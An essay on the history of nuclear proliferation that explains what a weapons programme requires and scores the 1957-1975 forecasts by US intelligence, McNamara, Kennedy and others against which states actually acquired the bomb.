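# Failed predictions of rapid nuclear proliferation and the role of tacit weapons knowledge

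## What does it take to become a nuclear-armed state, and which states have done it?

Nuclear proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to states that did not have them, has been slow. President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s, but in January 2026 only nine did. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, the yearly survey from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, list the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. They estimate the combined holdings at 12,187 warheads, almost 86 per cent of them Russian or American. A state counts as nuclear-armed if it possesses at least one working weapon, even if, like Israel, it has never said so.

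### The parts of a weapons programme

A state needs five things to become nuclear-armed. Its government has to decide that it wants the weapon. It has to obtain fissile material, either enriched uranium or separated plutonium, because a nuclear weapon is impossible without it. It needs a working design, and the workshops and skilled staff to build the device. It also needs a means of delivery, which in practice has meant aircraft or missiles.

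A state can have nearly everything it needs to build nuclear weapons except the political decision to do so, which is easy to overlook because satellite images don't show it. India set off a nuclear device in 1974. The political scientists Jo and Gartzke write in the notes to their proliferation data that India then held back from making weapons until the late 1980s.

Most of the money and labour for a first bomb goes into the fissile material. The best figures come from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, which spent about $1.9 billion up to the end of 1945. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists $1.19 billion for the Oak Ridge complex in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, $390 million for the Hanford works in Washington State, which made plutonium, and $74 million for Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. *The price of the Manhattan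 Project* (Wellerstein 2013) puts theரshare of the material-producing plants at some 80 per cent and that of Los Alamos at 4 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of all the spending went on "plant", which Wellerstein takes to mean construction and other one-off purchases. The United States was building an entire production system, and the handful of bombs it had by August 1945 were its first products.

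That balance conflicts with the popular story that the bomb was an achievement of physics. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, disputed that story as early as 1945, when he told Congress that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Wellerstein makes the same point about wartime Germany. German physicists were wrong about several things and behind on others, but their understanding was not hopelessly far off. Germany never came close to an industrial programme to produce the material.

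The Manhattan Project's workforce was also concentrated outside Los Alamos. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, found that 125,310 people worked on it at the peak in mid-1944, with a couple of thousand at most at Los Alamos and its associated sites. Turnover was high, at about 20 per cent a month among construction crews at Hanford, so he estimates that around 485,000 people, or roughly one American in 250, had worked on the project by August 1945. Estimates for the Soviet project run to about 600,000.

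These numbers, including the 80 per cent, come from one unusual programme and don't apply to every country. The Americans were in a hurry and built three different kinds of enrichment plant at once, alongside plutonium production. Britain, which could draw on its experience in the Manhattan Project, got its bomb comparatively cheaply, as Wellerstein notes in *Proliferation, Nuclear*. The gas centrifuge later made enrichment cheaper and easier to hide. The general ranking has held up better. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (1993) still judged fissile material the greatest single obstacle for most countries, taking into account cost, resources and the risk of discovery. Carlson (2021), writing on the nuclear fuel cycle for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, still calls the difficulty of developing enrichment and reprocessing (the extraction of plutonium from used reactor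 fuel) a major obstacle.

Delivery is the exception to the ranking only when a state wants more than a few bombs. In 1996 prices, the United States spent $76 million adapting 46 bombers and training their crews, not counting the price of the bombers, compared with about $20 billion on the Manhattan Project. According to Wellerstein, most of what the United States spent on nuclear weapons over the Cold War went to delivery systems.

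### Two kinds of knowledge

Design and manufacture also take both explicit and tacit knowledge. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, borrows her definitions of these from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so people can store it, copy it and pass it on without meeting the author. Tacit knowledge has not been written down, and perhaps could not be. People acquire it through practice or from someone who already has it, usually in person.

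For example, a baker can write down the quantities, oven temperature and baking time for a loaf of bread, and a stranger can follow them. It is harder to describe how the dough feels when it has been kneaded enough. An apprentice learns that by kneading a lot of dough, preferably next to someone who can tell them when it needs more.

Weapons work involves both explicit and tacit knowledge. The documents that Soviet spies took from the Manhattan Project contained explicit knowledge. Some scientists think tacit knowledge matters more, and Carrigan agrees, but the claim is contested. If it is right, someone who obtained a complete set of drawings would still have much of the work to do, and the skill could be lost when the people who have it die.

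### Exploring, pursuing, possessing

Many more governments have thought about building nuclear weapons than have built them, and treating the two groups as one causes much confusion. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* has workable definitions. A state is considering nuclear weapons if, without a dedicated programme, its leaders look into whether acquiring them is possible and desirable, or build up relevant capabilities. It is pursuing them if it has an active programme to acquire them or to become able to build them at short notice. It possesses them once it has a nuclear explosive device it can deliver.

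The data behind those categories come mainly from *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017), which reviews the record country by country. Some 31 states are known to have at least explored nuclear weapons since the late 1930s. About half of them, sixteen or seventeen, launched a weapons programme (two published abstracts of the paper differ by one). Ten of those, today's nine nuclear-armed states and South Africa, acquired deliverable weapons, and the other six or seven stopped before that point or failed.

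Latent capability, which much of the literature calls "nuclear latency", overlaps with these stages. A state has it when it has the industrial and scientific means to build a weapon but has not built one. Usually, such a state can enrich uranium or separate plutonium for civilian purposes and could turn the same plants to military use. Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, gives Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as current examples, since all three can make fissile material and few if any foreign observers think they are working on a bomb.

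Latency alone is therefore poor evidence that a state intends to build weapons. Russia has more than 40 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity, and RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that several countries are now considering their own enrichment plants in case their supply is cut. A government might also want a plant both for fuel and for the option of building weapons, and outsiders will struggle to tell which reason matters more.

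Estimates of the number of latent states vary widely. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, found 31 countries that developed the capacity to build a bomb at some time between 1939 and 2012, ten of which went on to build one. The match with Bleek's 31 is a coincidence, since he counted governments that explored the idea of building a bomb rather than countries that had the means. An earlier data set by the political scientist Richard Stoll lists 48 capable states in 1992 alone.

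Sagan (2010) explains in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* where a number like 48 comes from. Stoll used broad indicators such as steel output, electricity supply and car manufacture, and assumed that any state could buy uranium on the open market, which left out the hardest part of the problem. Some of the results were absurd. North Korea was not on the 1992 list, although it had already taken plutonium-bearing fuel out of its reactor. A later data set by Jo and Gartzke improved some of the indicators but still ranked Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea for 2001, five years before the first North Korean test.

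Public debate has had a similar problem, confusing know-how with capability. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, cited estimates that 40 or more countries had the know-how to produce nuclear weapons. He added that they would also need the fissile material. Sagan traces how others dropped this condition, until Greenpeace was attributing to ElBaradei the view that 35 to 40 countries could build a bomb within months. A country with no enrichment or reprocessing plant can have the know-how and still be unable to produce the fissile material.

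### Who has the bomb, and since when

For the first five states the date is easy, since each of them announced itself with a test. After that it gets harder.

| State | First test | Weapons acquired (approximate) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1945 | 1945 |
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | 1949 | 1949 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 1952 |
| France | 1960 | 1960 |
| China | 1964 | 1964 |
| Israel | None acknowledged | About 1967 |
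| India | 1974 | Late 1980s |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Some years before 1998 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 2006, or somewhat later |
| South Africa (no longer armed) | None known | 1980s |

It is hard to say which states have nuclear weapons, partly because of secrecy and partly because definitions differ. Hymans (2010), in *When Does a State Become a "Nuclear Weapon State"?*, contrasts two markers. The traditional one is the first nuclear test, which is public and hard to dispute. But a test isn't necessary, since the United States had never tested the type of bomb it dropped on Hiroshima. So since the 1990s many analysts have preferred an earlier marker, when a state has accumulated enough fissile material for one bomb.

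Hymans bases his objection to the second marker on North Korea. In November 1993, American intelligence judged it more likely than not that the country already had one or two weapons, because of the plutonium it was thought to hold. By 2002 the CIA's assessment to Congress was simply that it did. The 2006 test had such a small yield that Hymans counts it as a failure and North Korea as still unarmed that year. Few others are so strict, and North Korea is now clearly one of the nine nuclear-armed states, but he has a point that in the thirteen years before the test, having the material was not the same as having the bomb.

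India shows the opposite problem, which is that a test can come before a usable arsenal. Its government called the 1974 explosion peaceful and had no arsenal at the time. Even after the 1998 tests, with which India openly declared itself a nuclear power, it needed at least another year of work to have a force it could use. The date for India could reasonably be 1974, the late 1980s or 1998, depending on what one wants to know. For Pakistan, Wellerstein notes only that it probably had weapons well before it tested any. The Israeli date comes from Carl Robichaud in the magazine Asterisk and rests on leaks and intelligence, since Israel neither confirms nor denies having weapons.

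South Africa is the only state that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It made six in the 1980s and later dismantled them, though accounts of when range from 1989 to the early 1990s. It then submitted evidence of the dismantling to the IAEA.

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet nuclear weapons on their soil. After negotiations with Russia and the United States, they handed the weapons over to Russia in return for economic and security assistance. Our World in Data leaves all three off its list of possessors because none of them ever had operational control of the weapons. They are better described as having passed up a chance to seek that control than as having disarmed.

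### The treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), signed in 1968 and in force since 1970, legally recognises five of the nine as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. It limits this status to states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five agree not to help other states acquire nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline. All other members agree not to acquire nuclear weapons and to open their civilian nuclear sites to IAEA inspectors. In exchange, they keep the right to use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes.

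By 2005, more than 180 countries had pledged under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined but later left. How much the treaty itself limited the number of nuclear-armed states is disputed. The treaty does not forbid latent capability. A member may enrich uranium or separate plutonium on its own territory for peaceful purposes and under inspection, and Robichaud observes that a state can get very close to a weapon this way without breaking its promises.

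## What did the forecasts of the 1960s say, and where did they go wrong?

The forecasters of the late 1950s and 1960s were fairly good at judging which governments would be able to build a nuclear weapon but, with a few exceptions, bad at judging which ones would choose to. Their record also looks worse than it was because later writers have often mistaken lists of countries that could have built the bomb for predictions of which countries would build it.

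### The early estimates, 1957 to 1961

The American government began systematically forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons in 1957, in its National Intelligence Estimates, which recorded the agreed judgement of the CIA and the other intelligence agencies. Three states had the bomb at the time, so officials spoke of the "fourth country" problem. After France tested a bomb in February 1960, they called it the "Nth country" problem.

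*Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009), a history of these forecasts, reports that in the 1957 estimate analysts judged that Canada, France and Sweden could each produce nuclear weapons within ten years from their own resources, though Canada was the least inclined to. West Germany might be able to towards the end of the decade, and Japan would probably start a programme but pursue it slowly. Except in Japan's case, these judgments were mainly about capability. *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (National Security Archive 2005), a collection of the declassified texts, quotes the analysts' broader prediction that an increasing number of countries would almost certainly obtain nuclear weapons over the next decade. They were right about this, as France, China and Israel had all done so by 1967. But they had put China and Israel near the bottom of their list,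 and did not know that the French government had already taken the basic decisions.

Forecasters in 1960 estimated that Sweden would need seven to eight years to develop nuclear weapons and West Germany six to eight, and they expected a Chinese test between 1962 and 1964. They also listed seven countries (Italy, Norway, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia and Belgium) that would have the means but showed no interest.

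The most systematic work outside government came from the National Planning Association, an American research body, also in 1960. It graded countries in three tiers, using indices of technology and industry. The top tier held twelve countries that it judged able to make a few plutonium weapons within five years: Belgium, Canada, China, Czechoslovakia, France, East Germany, West Germany, Japan, Sweden, India, Italy and Switzerland. The middle tier held Australia, Austria, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, the Netherlands, Poland and Yugoslavia, which by Yusuf's account had the money and political will but too few technical staff. The bottom tier held Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, Norway, Spain and South Africa, which had the skills but lacked the money. In an update the following year, the Association extended the study to delivery and concluded that all these countries could deliver a bomb by air,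 if only crudely, so any state that had one would have a usable weapon at once.

Politicians were less careful to distinguish the means of making nuclear weapons from the weapons themselves. In his third debate with Richard Nixon, in October 1960, Kennedy said there were indications that, because of unspecified "new inventions", 10, 15 or 20 nations would have "a nuclear capacity" by the end of the next presidential term in 1964. The Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003) quotes the passage. Kennedy was perhaps not far off if he meant industrial capacity, but few listeners can have understood him that way.

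Intelligence analysts were getting better at separating whether a country could build nuclear weapons from whether it would. Their September 1961 estimate, which survives as the State Department's *Nuclear Weapons and Delivery Capabilities of Free World Countries* (1961), covers only non-communist countries. In the first half, they scored fourteen countries on uranium, research, power reactors and industry. They then noted that these scores did not show whether the countries would go ahead, and turned to politics. They judged that France had decided to build nuclear weapons and that Israel possibly had. Sweden and India might decide early enough to have a nuclear force by 1971. Canada could explode a device within one or two years of a decision, sooner than any other country that had not begun, but the analysts considered it an unlikely candidate.

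They also considered what kind of invention might make their figures wrong, and gave the gas centrifuge as an example, but they expected no such breakthrough for several years.

### McNamara's eight and Kennedy's twenty-five

Leonard Beaton and John Maddox, two British writers, built their 1962 book *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* around the same distinction. For each of ten countries they gave the year by which it could make a bomb, from 1957 for Canada to 1971 for Australia, and a note on the political mood. They described only China and West Germany as leaning towards nuclear weapons, and said West Germany wanted an arrangement with its allies. They cited India, Sweden, Israel and Canada as capable states that had chosen to abstain, and were right about Sweden and Canada. They thought other states would also abstain if the incentives were right.

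On 12 February 1963 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, sent Kennedy a secret memorandum on how nuclear weapons would spread with and without a ban on testing. According to Lavoy's *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (2004), McNamara told Kennedy that eight more states might acquire the weapon by 1973, and many more soon afterwards because the cost might fall by a factor of two to five. Lavoy and Yusuf both list the eight as China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel.

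Two of those names, Australia and South Africa, are uncertain. Lavoy also prints a table of McNamara's estimates for nineteen countries, which omits South Africa and lists the time to Australia's first test as "unclear". Apart from France, which had already tested, the table gives eight countries a time of ten years or less, and these include Canada and Italy instead of Australia and South Africa. The number eight is fairly secure, since Squassoni (2021), in *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation*, also takes it from the memorandum. The two disputed names come from Lavoy's and Yusuf's summaries. The discrepancy changes little, because on either list two of the eight countries, China and Israel, had weapons by 1973. The number that eventually acquired them is four if the list includes South Africa and three if it does not.

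Kennedy's famous warning came five weeks later, at a press conference on 21 March 1963. He said he was "haunted by the feeling" that, "unless we are successful", there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, up from four at the time, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. A little later he said he could see the possibility of a world in the 1970s in which 15, 20 or 25 nations had the weapon. *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard 2012) quotes both remarks but omits the condition "unless we are successful" from the first. Kennedy was arguing for a test ban, and he was describing the world he thought would follow without one.

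Kennedy's numbers were for all nuclear-armed states, including those that already had the weapons. Yusuf and Squassoni both report them as 15 to 25, or as many as 25, *new* nuclear-armed states, which makes the forecast look even more extreme than it was.

Lavoy writes that Kennedy based his forecast on McNamara's study, but the study's eight countries plus the four existing nuclear powers make only twelve by 1973. The rest of Kennedy's total must come from McNamara's looser remark about the many countries that might follow. Kennedy also left out the reasons for doubt. McNamara had graded each country's motive, and Squassoni recounts that the memorandum listed things that might hold governments back, including cost, the lack of a military need, legal restrictions and moral pressure.

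Three months after the press conference, the intelligence agencies delivered their own forecast, the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963). It is the best forecast of the decade and one of the least quoted. The analysts found that eight countries besides France had the resources to develop nuclear weapons and the means to deliver them within ten years. They believed that only China had started, and that Israel would probably try within several years unless outside pressure stopped it. They judged that India, Japan, Sweden, Canada, Italy and West Germany had kept to peaceful nuclear work. They concluded that nuclear weapons would not spread widely over the next ten years.

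Ten years later China and Israel had nuclear weapons and the other six did not.

For a long time nobody outside government could check this, because the CIA had blacked out the country names. The declassified text contradicts both Lavoy, who presumed that the eight were McNamara's eight, and Yusuf, who writes that the June estimate repeated McNamara's forecast. The countries match those in the table that Lavoy prints, including the number of years each would need, and Australia and South Africa are not among them. More importantly, McNamara listed states that might acquire the weapon, while the June analysts separated the eight that could from the two that probably would.

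The forecasts also included the caveat that several of the six countries were coming close to having every facility they needed, and that the number of nuclear-armed states could rise quickly if the restraints on those countries failed.

### After the Chinese test

Washington grew more pessimistic after China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964. Within days, US intelligence agencies issued a new estimate, which Burr (2012) published in full in *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's*. The analysts now thought India was more likely than not to decide to develop nuclear weapons within a few years, though they still expected no widespread proliferation. In 1963 they had expected Israel to try to build a bomb, but now they thought its leaders had probably not yet decided. In a background paper that December, the CIA went further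 and judged that Israel had probably decided against the bomb. The historian Avner Cohen, whose research Burr cites, found that Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion had already taken the basic decisions in 1962.

Some officials concluded that forecasting by capability was the wrong approach altogether. Rostow (1964) argued in *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation*, a State Department paper from that November, that each government's top leaders decided whether to build the weapon by making a political and military calculation, and that anyone who wanted to limit the spread had to examine what went into that calculation in each country.

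President Lyndon Johnson gave the problem to a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense. Gard recounts that the committee's January 1965 report warned that the world was fast approaching a point of no return. Like Kennedy's message, the committee's was conditional. The State Department's text of the *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation* says that a major American effort "has promise of success" in halting or slowing the spread.

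The next full estimate, of January 1966, had a much shorter list of potential nuclear powers, and most of the rich countries were no longer near the top. The analysts saw only India and Israel as serious contenders and thought India likely to begin a weapons programme within several years. They ranked these two ahead of Pakistan, South Africa and Egypt, all of which would need substantial outside help.

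Beaton moved the other way in *Must the Bomb Spread?*, also from 1966. He described a scenario in which eight more states would acquire nuclear weapons between 1975 and 1985 and the total would reach 32 by 1995, though he allowed that arms control agreements could change this. Yusuf calls it perhaps the most pessimistic scenario of the Cold War. Yusuf's two lists from the book name 24 future nuclear-armed states, including Greece, Finland and Indonesia. Adding the five states that already had the weapon gives 29. The missing three are probably India, Israel and Japan, which appear on neither list and which Beaton may have expected to acquire the weapon before 1975.

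### The score

The table uses the approximate acquisition dates given earlier, so it dates India's acquisition to the late 1980s rather than to its 1974 explosion. It leaves out countries that the forecasters saw as having no interest in nuclear weapons.

| Forecast | Countries named | Armed by the deadline | Armed at any time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US estimate, 1957 | Canada, France, Sweden, West Germany, Japan; by 1967 | 1 of 5 (France) | 1 of 5 |
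| US estimate, 1960 | China, Sweden, West Germany; by 1968 | 1 of 3 (China) | 1 of 3 |
| National Planning Association, 1960, top tier | 12 countries that could; by 1965 | 2 of 12 (France, China) | 3 of 12 (also India) |
| The same, all tiers | 26 countries; no single date | n/a | 4 of 26 (also South Africa) |
| US estimate, 1961 | France and Israel decided or possibly decided, Sweden and India might; by 1971 | 2 of 4 (France, Israel) | 3 of 4 (also India) |
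| Beaton and Maddox, 1962 | Canada, India, China, West Germany, Italy, Japan, Sweden, Israel, Switzerland, Australia could; by 1971 | 2 of 10 (China, Israel) | 3 of 10 (also India) |
| McNamara, February 1963 | China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany, Israel might; by 1973 | 2 of 8 (China, Israel) | 4 of 8 (also India, South Africa) |
| US estimate, June 1963: could | China, Israel, India, Japan, Sweden, Canada, Italy, West Germany; by 1973 | 2 of 8 (China, Israel) | 3 of 8 (also India) |
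| US estimate, June 1963: probably would | China, Israel; by 1973 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| US estimate, 1966 | India, Israel, then Pakistan, South Africa, Egypt; by 1976 | 1 of 5 (Israel) | 4 of 5 (all but Egypt) |
| Beaton, 1966 | 24 countries; by 1995 | 2 of 24 (Pakistan, South Africa) | 2 of 24 |

Kennedy estimated how many countries would have nuclear weapons but did not name them. He had said 10 to 20 by the end of 1964, when there were five. He feared there would be ten by 1970, when there were six, and 15 or 20 by 1975, when there were still six, or seven if India's test counts. The path Beaton described led to 32 in 1995, when there were eight.

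The "could" lists hold up rather well as claims about which countries were able to build a bomb. Fuhrmann and Tkach's count of 31 capable countries is close to Beaton's total. Belgium never built a bomb, but nobody had said it would, so it would be unfair to count its case as a failed forecast. The industrial spread that people worried about did take place, but most of the governments concerned did not use it to make weapons.

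The lists also missed countries that later built the weapon. The National Planning Association's three tiers omit Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, three of today's nine nuclear-armed states. Any method that ranked countries by industry would miss Pakistan and North Korea because they were poor. None of the 1960s lists that Yusuf reproduces includes North Korea, although he writes that every country that eventually built the weapon was on the lists of suspects.

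### The argument that the spread was inevitable

The gloomier forecasts were based on three premises: uranium, reactors and trained people were becoming cheaper and easier to get; any government able to build the bomb would sooner or later build it; and each new nuclear-armed state would frighten its neighbours into following. If all three were true, policy could slow the spread but not stop it.

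There was good evidence that many countries had the means to build a bomb. The intelligence analysts of June 1963 counted more than a hundred reactors running or under construction in states without the weapon, most of them small research reactors. They estimated that a minimal programme, producing one or two bombs a year, would cost $140 million to $180 million up to the first explosion, and noted that countries had less and less reason to repeat expensive mistakes. But costs rose steeply after the first few bombs. France had already spent about $2.5 billion on its nuclear programme, at least two-thirds of it for military purposes. The analysts thought most European governments would not bother, partly because they would need long-range bombers or missiles, and a token force would be of no use against the Soviet Union. The National Planning Association, by contrast, had treated delivery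 as a practically solved problem.

The forecasts' weak step was to infer intent from ability. Denis Healey, the British politician who later became Defence Secretary, wrote in March 1960 that no country so far had resisted making atomic weapons once it had the physical ability. He was generalising from the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, all victors of the Second World War with permanent seats on the UN Security Council. He had also chosen his cases by their outcome, which left out Canada, a country that by every American estimate could have had a bomb within a year or two of deciding to build one. Healey could have answered that Canada lacked the physical ability because it had no plant for separating plutonium on a useful scale. But a government usually builds such a plant because it has already decided that it wants the option of a bomb. If ability requires the plant,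 it includes most of the decision, and the rule that able states build bombs becomes nearly true by definition.

Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, tested the rule against the whole record. Even on the most pessimistic count he could find, only 39 states had engaged in nuclear activities that might lead to a weapon. Of those, 28 gave up and ten succeeded. More of the 28 stopped after acquiring a research reactor than before, which counts against the idea that technical progress leads governments to build weapons. He also found that later projects failed more often than early ones, and that those that succeeded took longer, even as the technology spread.

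The forecast by McNamara's staff went badly wrong because it considered how soon each country could test a weapon but not how strong its motive was. The staff had data on both, in a table that Lavoy prints. Apart from France, only China, Israel and West Germany are listed as able to test within ten years and as having at least a "moderate" motive. China and Israel built the weapon, and no country outside these three did so by 1973.

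The prediction that states would build the bomb out of fear of their neighbours was partly right, and Pelopidas dismisses it a little too quickly. Something like a chain did form in Asia, where China tested in 1964, India in 1974 and Pakistan in 1998. State Department analysts had foreseen in 1965 that Pakistan would follow India if India built the weapon, and would turn to China for help. But the chain took decades to form, and branches to other countries that forecasters thought just as likely never formed. In 1977 the American analysts Lewis Dunn and William Overholt drew five possible chains running through more than twenty countries, as far as Venezuela and the Philippines. Of those countries, only India, which had already tested a device, and Pakistan have since joined the nuclear-armed states.

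Pelopidas's main counter-example to the chain-reaction theory is Egypt. Its government began a military nuclear programme in the 1950s, when Israel's was little known and Egypt had the stronger conventional forces. It abandoned its ambitions around 1970, after losing the 1967 war and with much more reason to suspect an Israeli bomb. The theory predicts that Egypt would have sped up instead. This counts against the theory, but less clearly than Pelopidas suggests. Lavoy reports that President Gamal Abdel Nasser asked both the Soviet Union and China for nuclear arms, and both refused. Pelopidas considers Egypt's resources in the 1960s at least equal to those of Israel or Pakistan when they began, but the American analysts of 1963 thought Egypt so short of nearly everything that it could not build a weapon on its own for at least ten years. If the analysts were right, fear did make Egypt's government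 want the bomb, as the theory predicts, but it couldn't get one.

Pelopidas traces the thinking behind the forecasts to the word "proliferation", which came from biology, where it describes cells that multiply by dividing and, since the early twentieth century, cancers. He dates its use for nuclear weapons to the strategist Albert Wohlstetter in April 1961; before that, people had spoken of "dissemination". He argues that the word brought with it the ideas that weapons multiply by themselves, that one case sets off the next, and that the process is a disease, which left out governments and their choices. Even Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist who thought that a slow spread would make the world safer, assumed that the number of nuclear-armed states would keep rising.

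The dates don't fit this explanation of the early errors very well. Healey's rule, the National Planning Association's tiers and Kennedy's debate remark are all from 1960, before Wohlstetter's article. The June 1963 analysts used the word in their title and still forecast that little would happen. Pelopidas himself allows that the metaphor was not the only source of the belief. He is more persuasive about why people kept the belief after forecasts failed. They remember that India's test was a surprise but forget that intelligence agencies also failed to foresee South Africa giving up its arsenal. This makes the record seem to confirm that the number of nuclear-armed states only goes up.

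### Did the warnings defeat themselves?

A standard defence of Kennedy is that he said fifteen or twenty states would have the weapon unless something was done, and the forecast failed because people believed it and acted. On this view, the gap between 25 and nine measures the success of policy.

The defence works only if the forecaster stated the condition, somebody acted on the warning, and that action changed what particular governments did. Without these requirements, it could excuse any false alarm.

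Kennedy stated the condition and acted on it. The National Security Archive (2003) describes checking the spread of nuclear weapons as one of his central motives for seeking a test ban treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. It left underground testing legal, and some of Kennedy's advisers doubted that it could check the spread but thought it worth a try. Under Johnson, Gilpatric's committee raised the issue's priority. A programme drafted for the committee, published by the National Security Archive, included a non-proliferation agreement open to all states, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. Lavoy concludes that non-proliferation became a top priority under Johnson and that the spread slowed considerably as a result.

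The spread of nuclear weapons did slow. Six states acquired them between 1945 and 1967, about one every four years, and four more have done so since, about one every fifteen years.

But the defence fails for the forecasts of 1960, which were wrong, at least as forecasts of weapons. Kennedy's forecast of 10 to 20 states was for the end of 1964, and the National Planning Association's forecast of twelve was for 1965. By then the test ban had been in force for little more than a year and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not exist, so no policy response had had time to work.

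The estimate of June 1963 is an even bigger problem for the defence. It predated agreement on the test ban, and it predicted that China would refuse any agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons and that France and Israel probably would not sign one. It still forecast no widespread proliferation. If competent analysts with access to the secret evidence expected two new nuclear-armed states in ten years without a treaty, then treaties cannot explain the difference between two and Kennedy's larger numbers, at least up to 1973. The analysts did take other policies into account, however. They assumed that American alliances would last, and they wrote that German interest in a national weapon would rise if Germans came to doubt that the United States would defend them.

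Sweden may be the best evidence that the forecasts were self-defeating. The same analysts thought the Swedish decision uncertain and expected pressure on the government to grow if the weapon kept spreading and there was no progress towards a test ban or disarmament. Progress came within two months. This is at least the right kind of evidence, because the analysts had named a government and a condition that would affect it, and policy then changed that condition. The warnings evidently made too little difference in the cases of China and Israel, the two states the analysts expected to go ahead.

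A 1985 American reassessment concluded that the outlook had improved mainly because governments in developing countries had never wanted the weapon as much as analysts had once thought. It added that, to the extent that incentives had changed over the previous decade, the drawbacks of having a weapon had grown and the expected benefits had shrunk. This explanation seems about right. The forecasts overestimated demand from the start, and policy probably accounts for part of the gap between what they predicted and what happened. How much policy contributed, and through which countries, depends on what slowed the spread in each case.

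### Bombs that came earlier than expected

Forecasters also sometimes expected a bomb later than it came. In 1946 American intelligence expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By 1948 the analysts had narrowed this to mid-1950 at the earliest, with mid-1953 the most probable date. They repeated that judgement in a report issued five days before the Soviet test of August 1949, so their best guess was four years late.

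Estimates of when China would have a bomb changed several times. In 1957 the analysts thought it was more than ten years away. In 1960 they predicted 1962 to 1964, which was right. In 1962, after the Soviet Union had cut back its help, they thought a test might slip several years beyond 1963. In June 1963 they changed the estimate to late 1964 or later, and China tested in October 1964. Yusuf's verdict that the estimates completely missed China's progress is too harsh about the date, but he is partly right, because the analysts were wrong about which material China would use. They had based their date on a reactor they had seen in photographs and assumed that the bomb would use plutonium. China used enriched uranium, which the CIA had not expected to be ready before 1966 and thought more likely in 1968 or 1969.

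The forecasters also missed the French decision in 1957 and the Israeli decision in 1964. Overall, they overestimated the chance of a bomb in open, friendly, industrial countries, whose reactors they could count and whose parliaments debated the bomb in public, and underestimated it in countries whose governments had secretly decided to build one. India fits neither description, since analysts in 1964 expected an early decision, the test came ten years later, and by Yusuf's account almost nobody expected the open declaration of 1998.

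### Forecasts since 1975

India's 1974 explosion set off a second round of pessimism, this time about developing countries. The first American estimate after the test was fairly restrained. As quoted by the National Security Archive, it described Japan as unlikely to build weapons without a major shift among the great powers, and Argentina as unable to build them before the early 1980s even with foreign help. A CIA study from December 1975 was much gloomier. It held out "no hope of preventing nuclear proliferation", described the materials and technology as already too widely available for controls to work, and named ten countries with both the potential and the incentive to develop nuclear explosives: Taiwan, South Korea, Pakistan, Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Africa, Iran, Egypt and Spain. Two of the ten, Pakistan and South Africa, went on to build nuclear weapons, as did North Korea,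 which was again missing from the list.

A success rate of two out of ten is no better than that of the 1962 lists and worse than that of the 1966 estimate. But the later forecasters had learned to consider countries' incentives as well as their industrial capacity, and the countries they named had more often tried to build weapons. Libya had a programme until 2003, and Iran ran a clandestine one.

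Forecasts for individual countries improved in the 1980s. Analysts who in the 1970s had thought Japan almost certain to acquire nuclear weapons now thought it unlikely to, and most of them said the same of Brazil and Argentina. None of the three has acquired them. But the general tone of the forecasts hardly changed. In a 1982 estimate, the agencies still wrote as if more countries were certain to acquire nuclear weapons and only the timing was in doubt.

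After the Cold War the errors became more varied. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had dismantled its arsenal. The news surprised experts, some of whom still doubted it after the inspectors had finished. In 2003 the United States went to war over Iraqi weapons that its inspectors then could not find. Pelopidas notes that many specialists first suggested that the weapons had gone to Syria or were buried somewhere.

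When he wrote in 2011, the fashionable forecast was that the North Korean and Iranian programmes would set off a new wave of proliferation, pushing Japan, Egypt and Turkey towards nuclear weapons, and then Indonesia, Australia, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. None of the seven had nuclear weapons in 2026, and no state has joined the nine nuclear-armed states since North Korea. Gard warned in 2012 that many nations could soon be able to produce nuclear weapons at very short notice. Like the better lists of the 1960s, that warning was about capability. Squassoni, introducing a volume of essays on the next fifty years, offered only one easy prediction, that some states would continue to want nuclear weapons until everyone gave them up.

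## How far does published information take a bomb designer?

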